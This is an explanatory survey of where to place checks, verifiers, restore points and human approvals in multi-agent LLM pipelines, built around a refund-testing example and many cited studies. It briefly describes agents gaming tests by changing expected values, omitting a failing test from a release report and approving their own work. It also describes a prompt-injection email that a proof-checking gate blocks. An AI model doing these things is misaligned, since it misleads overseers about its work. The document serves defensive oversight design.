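Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most damage, since a misread instruction can affect everything that follows. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle steps. Middle steps that combined several inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of later steps that used a step's output made little difference.

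The resulting placement rule is short:

1. Check the last step.
2. If the budget allows another check, add one to the first step.
3. Add checks to the middle steps, starting with those that combine the most inputs.

With the same number of checks, this rule gave higher accuracy than spacing them evenly or placing them at random.

The budget matters because every check in this study was done by a language model, through methods such as a critique, a vote among several answers or a debate. A single check took up to 28.9 times as long as producing the output and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Expensive checks were not always better, and some lowered accuracy. On a set of tool-use tasks, the model answered 65.8% correctly without a check. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when a judge model wrote a new answer from several attempts, partly because the judge tended not to follow formatting instructions, but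 rose to 71.4% when the same judge only picked one of the attempts.

The system therefore also learns which kind of check suits each task. Ro and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 18.3% across three sets of tasks, compared with the same workflows without checks. Checking cost 26.0% less than in a competing method that searches for good workflows by trial. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably make fewer errors for the checks to correct.

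### Working ahead while a check runs

A check also causes delay if later steps wait for it. On most instruction, programming and mathematics tasks, the checks left 60–80% or more of outputs unchanged, so the wait was usually unnecessary. Sherlock lets later steps start while the check runs. If the check changes the output, the system discards the work that depended on the original output and redoes it.

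In the refund job, the test writer could start on all five test cases while another model worked out the expected refunds from the rule. If the check rejected only the refund for day 30, the test writer would redo that test and keep the other four.

The expected waste is the cost of the work done before the check finishes, multiplied by the chance that the check changes the output. If that chance is 20% and the later steps cost $0.50, working ahead wastes $0.10 on average. The table shows how much time the method saved.

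| Task set | Less time until all steps had run | Less time until all checks had finished |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection, following instructions | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA, mathematics | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 62.9% | 48.7% |

Sherlock has to determine whether a changed output differs enough to matter. For instructions and tool use, it measures how much the wording of the two versions overlaps. That measure failed for code and mathematics, where one changed character can make an answer wrong, so the system always redoes the work for those tasks.

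### Why the two studies point to different places

Singh and Pawar would prioritize a check at the earliest handoff and consider one at the last handoff hard to justify. Ro and colleagues check the last step before any other. Their recommendations concern different errors. Singh and Pawar planted every error at the start and examined how long a check could still find it. Ro and colleagues also planted faults in the last step, which no earlier check could have found.

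The refund pipeline can have both kinds. If the designer misreads "through day 30", the best time to notice is while the expected refund is still a single line next to the rule. If the release agent leaves the failing test for day 30 out of its report, every earlier artifact is correct, so only a check on the report can catch the omission. That check is easy because a program can compare the release report with the run report.

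The studies also differ in how well later agents could repair an early error. In the finance pipeline, the later agents had no access to the filings. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such access matters. The study split 120 hard arithmetic problems into four stages and planted a wrong intermediate result in the first. When each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, Qwen3-14B kept 37% of the accuracy it had without the fault. When the later stages also saw the original problem, it kept 69%. Showing the problem to only the next stage achieved nearly all of that gain and added about 60 tokens to a run of more than 900. Passing along all the earlier messages didn't help, because they contained the error.

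The same was true of an agent added to inspect the work. When given the original problem, the inspector raised the faulty pipeline's accuracy by 28 to 61 points, depending on the model. Without the problem, it changed no answers on two of the four models, and on the other two it lowered the accuracy of a fault-free pipeline by 19 and 13 points. Even a well-placed checkpoint is therefore of little use if the checker isn't told what the work was supposed to achieve.

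An error in material that every agent reads is more dangerous than one in a single message. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of workflow that answered questions from several documents. Errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, while errors in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4. In the refund job, the shared input is the written rule. If all the agents get last year's version, they will agree on the wrong answer, so the rule's version is worth checking before the first stage begins.

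Real failures also tend to begin early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to trace the origins of 95 failed runs. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. An agent can therefore do a lot of work that builds on a mistake before anyone sees its effect. The study did not examine successful runs, so it doesn't show that errors are more frequent early in those.

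### A rule for placing checks

Put together, these results suggest judging each possible checkpoint by five quantities:

- the chance that a wrong artifact arrives there and no other check would deal with it
- the chance that the check recognizes the error at that point
- the chance that rejection leads to a repair
- the loss that a repair would prevent, which is smaller if later stages would probably correct the error anyway
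- the cost of the check, including delay and the good work it rejects

The product of the first four is the expected saving, and the checkpoint is worth having if this exceeds the cost. Anand and Singh's price rule covers most of this calculation but assumes that a caught error does no further harm. In the finance pipeline, agents often received a correction but didn't make it, so the calculation should count repair separately.

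Besides adding expense, a check can leave an agent with fewer tokens for its own work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models agents with a fixed allowance of tokens and subtracts the tokens used by the check and one retry from the allowance of the agent being checked. In this model, a check helps only if it prevents more failures than the agent would have avoided by using those tokens itself.

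To apply the rule to the refund pipeline, suppose an error that reaches customers costs the shop $200, while one that only misleads the investigator costs less.

| Check | Wrong | Caught | Repaired | Loss | Saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person or another model compares the expected refunds with the rule | 10% | 80% | 90% | $200 | $14.40 | $2.00 |
| A program compares the test file with the approved cases | 5% | 99% | 99% | $40 | $1.96 | $0.01 |
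| A program confirms that the tests ran on the right version | 2% | 99% | 99% | $200 | $3.92 | $0.01 |
| An LLM judge compares the diagnosis with the rule | 10% | 50% | 80% | $50 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| A program compares the release report with the run report | 3% | 99% | 99% | $200 | $5.88 | $0.01 |
| A person traces the expected refunds back to the rule just before release | 2.8% | 50% | 90% | $200 | $2.52 | $3.00 |

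The most valuable checks are near the start and end of the pipeline. Checks in the middle save less, but most of them are programs that need almost no resources to run, so there is little reason to leave them out.

The last row shows why the team has to consider the checks together. The first check catches and repairs 72% of the wrong refunds, so only 2.8% of refunds are still wrong when the late review begins, and the review costs more than it saves. Without the first check, 10% would be wrong, and the $3.00 review would save $9.00.

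Even $2.52 may be too high, because it holds only if the second reviewer is as likely to notice the remaining errors as any others. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that several checks may share a blind spot if their models were trained on similar data, and that each added stage of checking tends to help less.

A team can add checks one at a time, each time choosing the one that saves the most for its cost and then recalculating the savings from those that remain. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) analyses this method for a group of cheap agents corrected by a few expensive ones. In its model, the method always achieves at least 63% of the largest error reduction possible on the same budget.

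Direct evidence supports putting the most valuable check of a test pipeline near the start. Konstantinou found that the detection rate was 14% for tests written after faulty code and 25% when the model wrote the tests first. The designer should therefore settle the expected refunds, and someone should check them, before any agent reads the shop's program.

### Restore points and how far apart to put them

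When a check rejects an artifact, the work has to go back to an earlier point, usually a restore point saved when the previous check passed. Placing checks closer together reduces how much work a rejection throws away, but if they are too close, running them takes more time and compute than the work itself.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* calculates the best distance for a chain of *n* steps. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*, a check costs as much as *c* steps, and the check is perfect. With a check after every *k* steps, the chain has *n*/*k* segments. One attempt at a segment costs *k* + *c*, and the expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − *e*)^*k*, because all *k* steps have to be right. The expected total cost is

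(*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *e*)^(−*k*)

With 16 steps, an error rate of 5% and a check that costs as much as four steps, the cost works out as follows.

| Steps between checks | Expected cost, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84 |
| 4 | 39 |
| 8 | 36 |
| 16 | 45 |

When errors are rare and checks take fairly little work, the best distance between checkpoints is roughly the square root of *c*/*e*. Engineers have long used a similar rule to decide how often a large computer should save its state. But if checking eight steps takes eight times as much work as checking one, waiting saves nothing and it is best to check every step. This applies to a reviewer who compares expected refunds with the refund rule line by line.

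The researchers tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with 16-step chains of arithmetic on very large numbers, where the model made an error in about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. With a check every four steps, the interval set in advance by the rule, it finished 99 of 100 correctly and took about 25 steps per chain. The checks were much easier than they would be for most work because a program had combined each segment's arithmetic into one formula.

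Going back also helps only if the next attempt is different. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the problem was a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A designer who returns to the moment before reading "through day 30" may misread it in the same way, so the system has to keep the reason for the rejection when it restores the earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and the files and programs it was working on, but keeps a memory of what earlier attempts did.

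### Actions that a restore point can't reverse

Suppose the runner connects to the shop's live payment system by mistake, and the test for day 30 sends a customer $2. Restoring the pipeline returns the test file and the agent's memory to their earlier state, but the customer still has the money. When the agent resumes, it may run the test again and send the customer another $2.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates three kinds of reversal. A system can restore its own stored information, make up for a half-finished series of steps, or undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. It found the last kind to be the rarest. *ACRFence* (2026) examined 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an action runs exactly once when an agent resumes from a restore point.

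Payment software usually prevents duplicate payments by attaching an identifier to each request, so the payment service can recognize a repeat. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains why this can fail with agents. After a restore, the model writes the request again, possibly with different wording or details. An identifier calculated from the request will then change too, and the service will treat the request as a new payment. ACRFence deals with this by recording irreversible effects and using the record to limit what a restored agent can retry.

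Some systems plan how to recover from an action before they take it. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps for a proposed action, so that someone can inspect them before approving it. It also describes SagaLLM, an earlier system that writes a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order after a failure. Compensating actions may not fully reverse what happened. For example, the shop can ask for its $2 back, but it can't make a customer forget an email. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes the same distinction for disclosures and does not count a restored file as proof that a leak has been undone.

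Under the placement rule, the check for these actions has to come immediately before the action, and if the possible loss is large, a person may have to approve it. A check that runs afterwards has almost no chance of leading to a repair, so its expected saving is close to zero however many errors it finds. Sherlock's method of working ahead is unsuitable for these actions because it depends on being able to discard the work.

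This need not slow down the rest of the pipeline, since few steps have lasting effects. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built practice websites for agents on this principle. Agents can click, scroll and type freely, but a step that changes stored data, such as submitting an order, must first pass a check on its conditions and on the data it may change. If the step fails the check, the website keeps its previous state. The refund pipeline could likewise let the runner execute any test against a copy of the shop's program, and require a check before any step that reaches the live payment system.

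## Who may declare a stage finished, and on what evidence?

A checkpoint protects later stages only if the agent that did the work can't also approve it. A *governed pipeline* is a workflow with fixed roles, permissions, checkpoints, records and points of human approval. The table shows what these rules do for the refund job.

| Rule | In the refund pipeline | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate producers and checkers | The test writer can't accept its own test file | An agent approving its own work |
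| Limited permissions | The test writer can edit tests but not the approved test cases | Changing $4 to $2 to get a pass |
| Expected results fixed first | Someone confirms the refund for day 30 before any agent runs the program | Copying the expected refund from the program |
| A record of each decision | The log shows who accepted which version, and why | Confusion later about what anyone checked |
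| A rule for ambiguous cases | A case stays open while its clause is unclear | Counting an open question as a success |

### Verify-gated completion

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system where an agent can propose that a task is complete but can't decide that it is. A task goes through four steps:

1. The system records the goal, the success criteria and the task's owner.
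2. A worker agent does the task and files a claim that it is complete, along with its evidence. The evidence file has to list what is missing as well as what is there.
3. A verifier, which can read the work but not change it, tests the claim against eleven conditions. For example, the claim must match the current goal, the evidence must be strong enough, and no one may be relying on outdated information.
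4. If all eleven conditions hold, the system accepts the task as complete. Otherwise the task stays open, and if someone can still repair it, the system names a person or agent to do so and the next action.

An unclear or missing entry counts as a refusal, which engineers call *failing closed*. The verifier has read-only access so that it can't repair a faulty test and then accept it. If it did, it would be approving its own work, and readers of the log could no longer tell checking from repair.

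The verifier accepted 1,791 of the 1,800 claims with a recorded outcome, or 99.5%. However, all but 17 of the claims came from tests, drills and other non-production activity, and 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting. Of the 17 production claims, the verifier accepted nine and blocked eight. The log records the same generic reason for all eight, so it is unclear whether blocking them stopped bad work or delayed good work.

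Nguyen and Tran also ran a second, rule-based checker whose verdicts had no effect. It agreed with the final outcome in 98.6% of 1,548 comparable cases. But the system had blocked only two of the 518 claims that this checker flagged as risky. Because the system blocked so few cases, a checker that approved everything would have agreed even more often. Nguyen and Tran therefore kept the rule-based checker's verdicts advisory.

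The paper describes the work as a case study and "not a benchmark or production-validation study". It does not compare the system with one that had no verifier, so the results show that people can build a verifier gate and inspect its decisions, but not that the gate reduces errors.

### Fixing the expected results first

A verifier also needs something to compare the work with. *DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the datasheets of electronic components, which are the manufacturers' specifications, into structured models that other agents can query. A temperature sensor's datasheet, for instance, gives the formula for converting the sensor's raw reading into degrees.

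Before any agent builds a model, other agents work out reference results from the datasheet's examples, default settings and formulas. Each module of the model has one implementer and a separate verifier, which runs the module and compares its output with the reference results. If they differ, the implementer repairs the module and the verifier repeats the comparison with the same reference results.

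Similarly, if a real component such as a chip behaves differently from its datasheet, the system records the measurement for that component but doesn't change the specification.

An agent with access to these models scored 97 out of 100 on questions about ten components, compared with 87 for an agent that had only the datasheets, and used 44.8% fewer tokens. It produced a driver, the software that controls a component, in an average of 25 seconds, compared with 737 seconds for the other agent. But it started from a ready-made driver, and the timing excluded the work of preparing that driver. On three complete applications, both agents' programs passed the functional checks. Yang and colleagues did not test a version whose implementers checked their own work, so we can't tell how much the separation of roles contributed.

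### Recorded failures that stopped nothing

In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) tested seven checkpoints in a simulated hospital department where robots on four lines sort surgical instruments. An operator types a request, such as a target of at least 90 instruments an hour on line 1, and a language model turns it into a specification. The system then simulates three candidate plans, rejects any that break a constraint, and recommends the best of the rest to the operator. The table shows the results for 30 test records.

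| Checkpoint | Question | Evaluated | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is the input valid? | 30 | 22 |
| 1 | Did the system identify the intent and required details? | 30 | 26 |
| 2 | Does the output have the right structure? | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | Does it preserve the meaning of the request? | 27 | 14 |
| 4 | Did the simulation run and produce the evidence? | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Did the results meet the constraints? | 7 | 4 |
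| 6 | Does a person accept the complete record? | 4 | 4 |

The number evaluated varies because different kinds of request need different checks. A question about current settings, for example, never needs a simulation. All 12 structured outputs had the right format, but 13 of the 27 records evaluated for meaning failed.

A failure in this table doesn't necessarily mean the system stopped work, because the researchers evaluated some checkpoints afterwards from saved records. In one case, the operator asked the robots to handle everything except scissors first. The system turned this into "first come, first served" and simulated that rule. The simulation reported no departures from the priority rule because it checked against "first come, first served" instead of the operator's rule. The system eventually rejected the plan because it was too slow. In another case, the operator set a target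 for line −2, which doesn't exist. The invalid line passed validation, and work stopped only because the test script cancelled it.

A checkpoint's savings depend on whether its rejections lead to repairs. To help decide whether the checkpoint is worth having, a decision record should say when the check ran, what it found, whether work stopped and what stopped it. UCAgent's labels connect a failing test to its explanation, but this record would also show whether anyone acted on the failure.

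The verdicts in a record can also be wrong. The test script passed 18 of the 28 workflow cases, but the researchers reviewed the results and found that four of those passes were mistaken and that the script had failed three correct responses.

The perfect score at the last checkpoint is weak evidence of how well human review works. The four records came from only three separate simulation runs, and the researchers did the review themselves. They found nothing wrong, so the result doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

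### Actions that need a proof

A stricter arrangement, proposed in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), requires an agent to attach a mathematical proof to every use of a tool. The contract is a formal agreement about what must stay true throughout the job. A program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's only access to the tools, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

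In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed model rates at 7 or higher. The agent first tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock can block both actions without detecting the agent's motives or recognizing the email as an attack.

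The same mechanism determines when the job is finished. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it when the agent proves that the three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. The family doesn't have to approve the payment. The agent can't supply this proof while the visa is still pending, so it can't collect the fee early.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold whatever the agent does, provided that the tools, records and Airlock behave as described. They also point out that a contract can fail to express what people want, for example by requiring a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. The agent may also be unable to find a proof in time. The researchers leave practical evaluation to future work.

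### Where human approval belongs

In the refund job, a person should make four kinds of decision:

- **What a requirement means.** The shop has to decide whether day 1 is the day of purchase or the day after.
- **Disputed expected results.** If two models read the rule and give different refunds for day 30, someone with authority over the rule should settle it.
- **Accepted risks.** The shop may choose to release the program with a known bug, or without testing an unusual kind of purchase.
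- **Irreversible actions.** Someone should approve any test that could send real money to a customer.

To document accepted risks, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording whether the parties have proved each assumption behind a guarantee, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk through measures such as monitoring, or accepted the risk. An assumption can have more than one of these labels. Reviewers also seem to want a named person to answer for such decisions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that people reviewing AI-written code changes said they look for credible validation and a clearly accountable person, though the study did not observe their reviews.

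For costly or irreversible actions, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls for supervision while the agent is working, because people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

Some evidence also suggests that people and models notice different problems. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. About 25% of people's comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of AI reviewers'. Formatting accounted for 3% of people's comments and 19% of AI reviewers'. Three AI reviewers then examined changes about which people had raised 1,912 concerns. The best reviewer raised 3.9% of those concerns, and the three together raised 6.9%. This doesn't show that people found more faults overall, since people's concerns were the standard.

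Missing information was also hard to detect in a test with planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A person who approves a list of test conditions should therefore spend some time looking for what is missing from it.

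### How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people can evaluate an agent's work by giving 36 participants short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the provided tests but contained a planted defect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

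Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows where their checking fell short.

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 |
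| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. In one task, a program meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

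After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. This suggests that feedback can help, although practice may also have contributed. Success varied by task, from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues used small planted defects, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

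Expert reviewers can also disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level statistical training looked for major errors in 40 data analyses by agents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.30 out of 1.

### More work for each reviewer

Reviewers also have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Developers there submit code as *pull requests*, proposed changes that others can review before the company adopts them. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

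| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues see as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals don't capture every defect or show whether the code has become harder to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully.

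People review little of agents' work in other settings too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000.

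A pipeline should therefore send people fewer decisions and give them better evidence for each one. For the disputed refund on day 30, the reviewer needs the clause, the two proposed refunds and the reason for each, not the full log. The amount of human review a system needs is also worth measuring. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone, but to reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

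### Do approvals and records find errors?

All this could just create paperwork. Agents would fill in claims, verifiers would accept almost all of them, and busy people would approve the rest without finding anything wrong. The results above don't rule this out. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that the overhead can outweigh the benefit when errors do little harm.

A high approval rate can't settle the question, because it could mean that the work is good or that the check is weak. A better test would run the same tasks with and without the approval step, using the same models and including some known errors. Ko and Lin propose comparisons of this kind, in which researchers add or remove one check at a time. The results should include:

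- wrong artifacts released
- correct artifacts refused
- rejected artifacts successfully repaired
- tasks completed
- human time and computing used

The second and fourth measures matter because a gate that refuses everything never releases an error. Litvak's test, for example, didn't measure false alarms.

Suppose the shop plants 20 wrong refunds among 200 test cases, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each case. At $60 an hour, the review costs $400. If an error that reaches customers costs $200 and the reviewer catches eight, the review would save $1,600 on the same errors in real work. If the reviewer catches only one, it would save $200, half its cost. The cost of any correct cases the reviewer refused would also have to be subtracted. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, so the shop should choose them from mistakes its agents have actually made.

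Decision records need a separate test because they may be useful mainly after something has gone wrong. Researchers could give investigators the same failed runs with and without these records and measure how often the investigators find the stage that caused the failure. Chen and colleagues found that fuller records made failures easier to trace, which suggests that good records can help. But their study covered records of what agents received and produced, not of who approved the work.

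## How small should the sub-tasks be?

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. A job can have about 10 steps at 99% reliability, or about 105 at 99.9%, and still have a 90% chance of success.

Steps are often not independent, and then the average error rate is a poor predictor of how many runs succeed. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors across 100 runs of 100 steps each, an error rate of 1%. If all the errors fall in one run, perhaps because the agent misread its instructions at the start, the other 99 runs succeed. If each run has one error, at the same difficult step, none succeed.

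Cutting a job into smaller pieces lets a system correct a mistake before the next decision depends on it, and lets each agent work with less material. But it doesn't reduce the number of decisions an agent has to get right, and every cut adds a handoff where information can get lost.

### A million steps, one model call each

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task as finely as possible to solve the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

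MAKER makes each move as follows:

1. A model call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns one move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it.
3. The system keeps sampling until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning answer's position becomes the input for the next move.

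If each sample is correct with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

For a job of *s* steps, raising this probability to the power *s* gives the chance of a perfect run. The table shows the result for 20 disks.

| Lead required (*k*) | 99% of samples correct | 99.9% of samples correct |
|---|---|---|
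| 1 (no vote) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | almost 100% |

The expected cost is about

*csk* / (*v*(2*p* − 1))

where *c* is the cost of one sample and *v* is the share of responses that the system doesn't discard. At 99.9% reliability and a lead of three, this comes to just over three usable samples per move, or about 3.15 million in all. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer job needs few extra votes per step.

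If each call makes *m* moves instead of one, the cost is divided by a further *p*^(*m* − 1), because two long answers rarely agree on every move. At 99% reliability per move, ten-move calls cost only about 9% more than one-move calls, but 100-move calls cost 2.7 times as much and 1,000-move calls about 23,000 times as much. The formula is therefore a strong reason to avoid very long parts, but only a weak reason to prefer one move per call to ten. It also leaves out the cost of resending the instructions with every call, which favours somewhat larger parts.

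Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, because they estimated that stronger models would cost more for the same reliability. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, the model made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Discarding suspicious responses mainly reduced repeated errors. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but removing them and the badly formatted ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

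The puzzle also suits this method unusually well.

| What helped | Tower of Hanoi | Writing refund tests |
|---|---|---|
| A known procedure | Every prompt contains the full strategy | No procedure lists every condition worth testing |
| A compact state | The next agent needs only the position of 20 disks | A test writer needs only the approved cases, but an investigator may need the rule, the code and the logs |
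| Answers that a program can compare | Two moves are either the same or different | Two test files can look different and test the same thing |
| Steps of similar difficulty | The error rate barely changes as disks are added | "Through day 30" is easier to misread than day 10 |

Meyerson and colleagues tested only the carrying out of a plan, which they distinguish from devising one. They chose the puzzle to study reliability over many steps, and acknowledge that a short program can solve it. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using a version that splits the task into parts itself.

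The vote picks the answer that the model gives most often, without checking it against the rules of the puzzle. It therefore removes occasional mistakes, but not a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one.

### Steps that stay wrong however many votes there are

The voting formula works only if *p* is above one half. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the correct answer wins about 23% of the time. If it needs a lead of ten, the correct answer wins less than 2% of the time, so more voting makes the result worse.

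*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones, separated by an empty cell, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. With *n* checkers of each colour, the solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With 13 of each colour, that is only 195 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, never finished that version when it made each move in isolation and voted on it.

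Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. When it was wrong, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the new position incorrectly. For example, when a checker joined a long row of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one checker out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Later agents receive only the current position, with no history to compare it with, so a single wrong vote ruins the run.

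Their method, LEAD, gives the model more context at the points where it seems unsure:

1. The model predicts the next move several times, each time seeing only the current position.
2. If all the predictions agree, the system accepts the move.
3. If they differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and also from the one before it. The system throws away any sequence that conflicts with moves it has already accepted.
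4. Each remaining sequence votes for the move it contains at the current point, until one move leads by three.

The model can fail a step when it starts there but get the same step right when it starts from an earlier position. The table shows results for o4-mini over 50 runs.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD | Tokens per run, voting | Tokens per run, LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
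| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% | 1.0 million | 3.8 million |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% | 1.3 million | 5.6 million |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% | 1.5 million | 7.0 million |

The success rate may be higher with 13 checkers than with 12 because of chance, or because the number of first-round predictions rose with the number of checkers. With 13 checkers, success fell from 76% to 28% when the sequences stopped at the current move instead of looking ahead. It fell to zero when the system used only sequences that started from the current position, so predicting the move from more than one starting point mattered most.

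LEAD also misses errors that all the first predictions share, since it looks ahead only if those predictions disagree. In the longest puzzles, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model often gave the same wrong answer in every first-round prediction. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first-round predictions to 70 to make disagreement likely enough.

A simpler remedy, counting the cells, might have worked here. A board with 13 checkers of each colour always has 27 cells, so a program that counted them would reject a position with a checker missing. The correct answer could then win even if the model produced it only 40% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé were studying what models can do without outside tools and didn't test this. They found that different models struggle with largely different steps, which suggests that mixing models would help too.

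### What a handoff costs

Both puzzles have a small state that one agent can pass to the next in full. In most jobs, the agent has to summarize what it has done, and the summary leaves things out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* weighs this loss against the harm done by a long context, where the context is all the text a model processes at each step.

The *attention tax* is the extra failure that comes from a longer context. The *handoff tax* is the extra failure that comes from starting with a summary instead of the full history. Dividing the work reduces failure when the total attention tax it avoids exceeds the total handoff tax it adds.

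To add up these effects over many steps, the paper measures each step's loss as the negative logarithm of its chance of success. For small risks, this is nearly the same as the chance of failure, so a handoff tax of 0.02 means that a handoff spoils the work about 2% of the time. Let *h* be the handoff tax, *k* the number of tokens that each step adds to the context, *s* the length of the summary and *λ* the extra loss per token of context. If the loss rises in a straight line as the context grows, a chain of agents that each do one step beats a single agent once the number of steps exceeds

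2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*)

The paper's example is an agent that goes through a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, *λ* is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02. The formula gives 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions.

For long jobs, the best number of steps per agent is roughly the square root of 2*h*/(*λk*), which is about 4.5 here, so handing off after every transaction is still not the best arrangement. The table applies the paper's model to three arrangements.

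| Transactions | One agent | New agent for each transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 5% | 16% |

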